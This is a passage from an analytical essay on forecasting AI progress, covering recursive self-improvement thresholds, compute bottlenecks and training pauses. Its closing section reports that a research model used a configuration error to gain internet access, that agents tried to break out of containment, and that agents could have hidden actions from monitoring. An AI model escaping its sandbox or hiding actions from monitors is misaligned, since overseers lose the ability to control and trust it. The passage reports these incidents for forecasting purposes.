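The main objection to these forecasts is that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI. Progress might then continue at its present speed, or accelerate, even if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that compute, not labour, limits research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could speed up its own progress without any growth in human staff or compute. Whitfill is also one of the authors. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index and follow what happens after a gain of one point:

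1. The better model raises total research effort by some fraction $x$.
2. The additional effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about the same fraction, because research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
3. Greater efficiency has the same effect as more training compute, and a small increase of a fraction $x$ is worth about $6.5x$ points.

If $6.5x$ is greater than 1, each gain leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates without outside help. This requires $x$ to be at least 0.15, meaning each additional point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

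The best available estimate is about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when the leading Claude model was 16 points lower, there was no clear gain. A fourfold gain spread over those 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer is very likely too high. By the same method, a twofold gain would give 4% per point, and reaching the threshold would take nearly a twelvefold gain.

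But 9% is an average, and the effect is probably increasing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of those 16 points, the effect would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the feedback cannot yet sustain itself, and even weaker evidence that this will remain true.

Replacing some of the lost growth in spending is easier than passing this threshold. Let $L = 6.5x$ be the strength of the feedback. If research inputs grow at a rate $g_R$ and training compute at a rate $g_T$, the calibrated model implies that effective compute eventually grows at a rate

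$$\frac{g_R + g_T}{1 - L}$$

With $L$ below 1, progress would die out if people stopped adding researchers and compute, but AI multiplies the effect of whatever growth remains. If both inputs grow only 1.4-fold a year, the results are:

| Gain in researchers' productivity over 16 points | $L$ | Growth of effective compute per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0× | 4 |
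| Twofold | 0.28 | 2.6× | 6 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 4.7× | 10 |

The index now rises by about 14 points a year, so a feedback loop well below the threshold could make up for a good part of the growth lost to slower spending. The last row is probably too optimistic, though. With today's growth in staff and compute, the same formula predicts that effective compute will eventually grow several hundredfold a year. Nobody has observed growth that fast, so either the feedback is weaker than 0.56 or it is too new to have had its full effect.

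Some direct evidence suggests that AI already does useful research. Anthropic compared its models' choices about how to proceed in research with its researchers' choices. Models from 2025 chose better about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. METR also found that AI use caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. All of this evidence comes from the companies or from data that outsiders can't check.

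The 100-fold growth also shows a problem with treating research by AI as a substitute for compute, because AI researchers run on the same chips and also need to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If a thousand AI researchers had to share the chips that now serve a hundred people, most would be waiting for results.

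Better algorithms may require larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found faster algorithmic progress at large scale than at small scale. In an extreme version of this dependence, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithmic efficiency to 10,000 then has no effect unless training compute also rises. Reality is probably less extreme, but an AI that found excellent algorithms during a spending freeze might not have the computers to benefit from them.

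AI could also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency only about doubles. This would look like a burst of rapid progress followed by a slowdown, unless AI also improved the other stage.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, warns against using the speed of progress to judge whether such feedback sustains itself. In his basic model, more compute makes progress faster without changing whether each gain leads to a larger one. A company could therefore improve very quickly just because it spends a lot, and a self-sustaining process could start too slowly for anyone to notice. The model also implies that a spending cut would slow a self-sustaining process but not end it. In Cunningham and colleagues'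 examples, however, a shortage of compute can weaken the feedback itself, so a cut might end the process.

Burtsev shows that time also limits the process, because gains can't compound faster than developers can put them into a new model. If each gain produced another that was 1.5 times as large and every cycle took six months, the effect of an initial improvement could grow at most 2.25-fold a year, no matter how much compute the company had.

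Forecasters would learn the most from a period in which compute growth slowed at one company but not at another. If both kept improving at the same pace, AI research would be a good substitute for spending. So far, compute has grown quickly at all the leading companies.

### Pauses by decision

Developers can also stop training while they still have the money and chips to continue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after blocking internet access and fixing flaws that its own AI agents found when they tried to break out. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement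 learning and internal use of these models.

A short pause has a different effect from a lasting slowdown in spending. If a time horizon doubles every four months and all progress stops for one month, the horizon is 16% lower than it would otherwise have been, but afterwards it grows as fast as before. The loss may be smaller, because data-centre construction continues during a pause and researchers can prepare the next training run. A two-year pause would be more serious, though a company could then restart with much better hardware.

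More pauses are possible. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. A security problem could therefore flatten a chart of AI progress for a few months without any change in the scaling law or in investors' willingness to pay.
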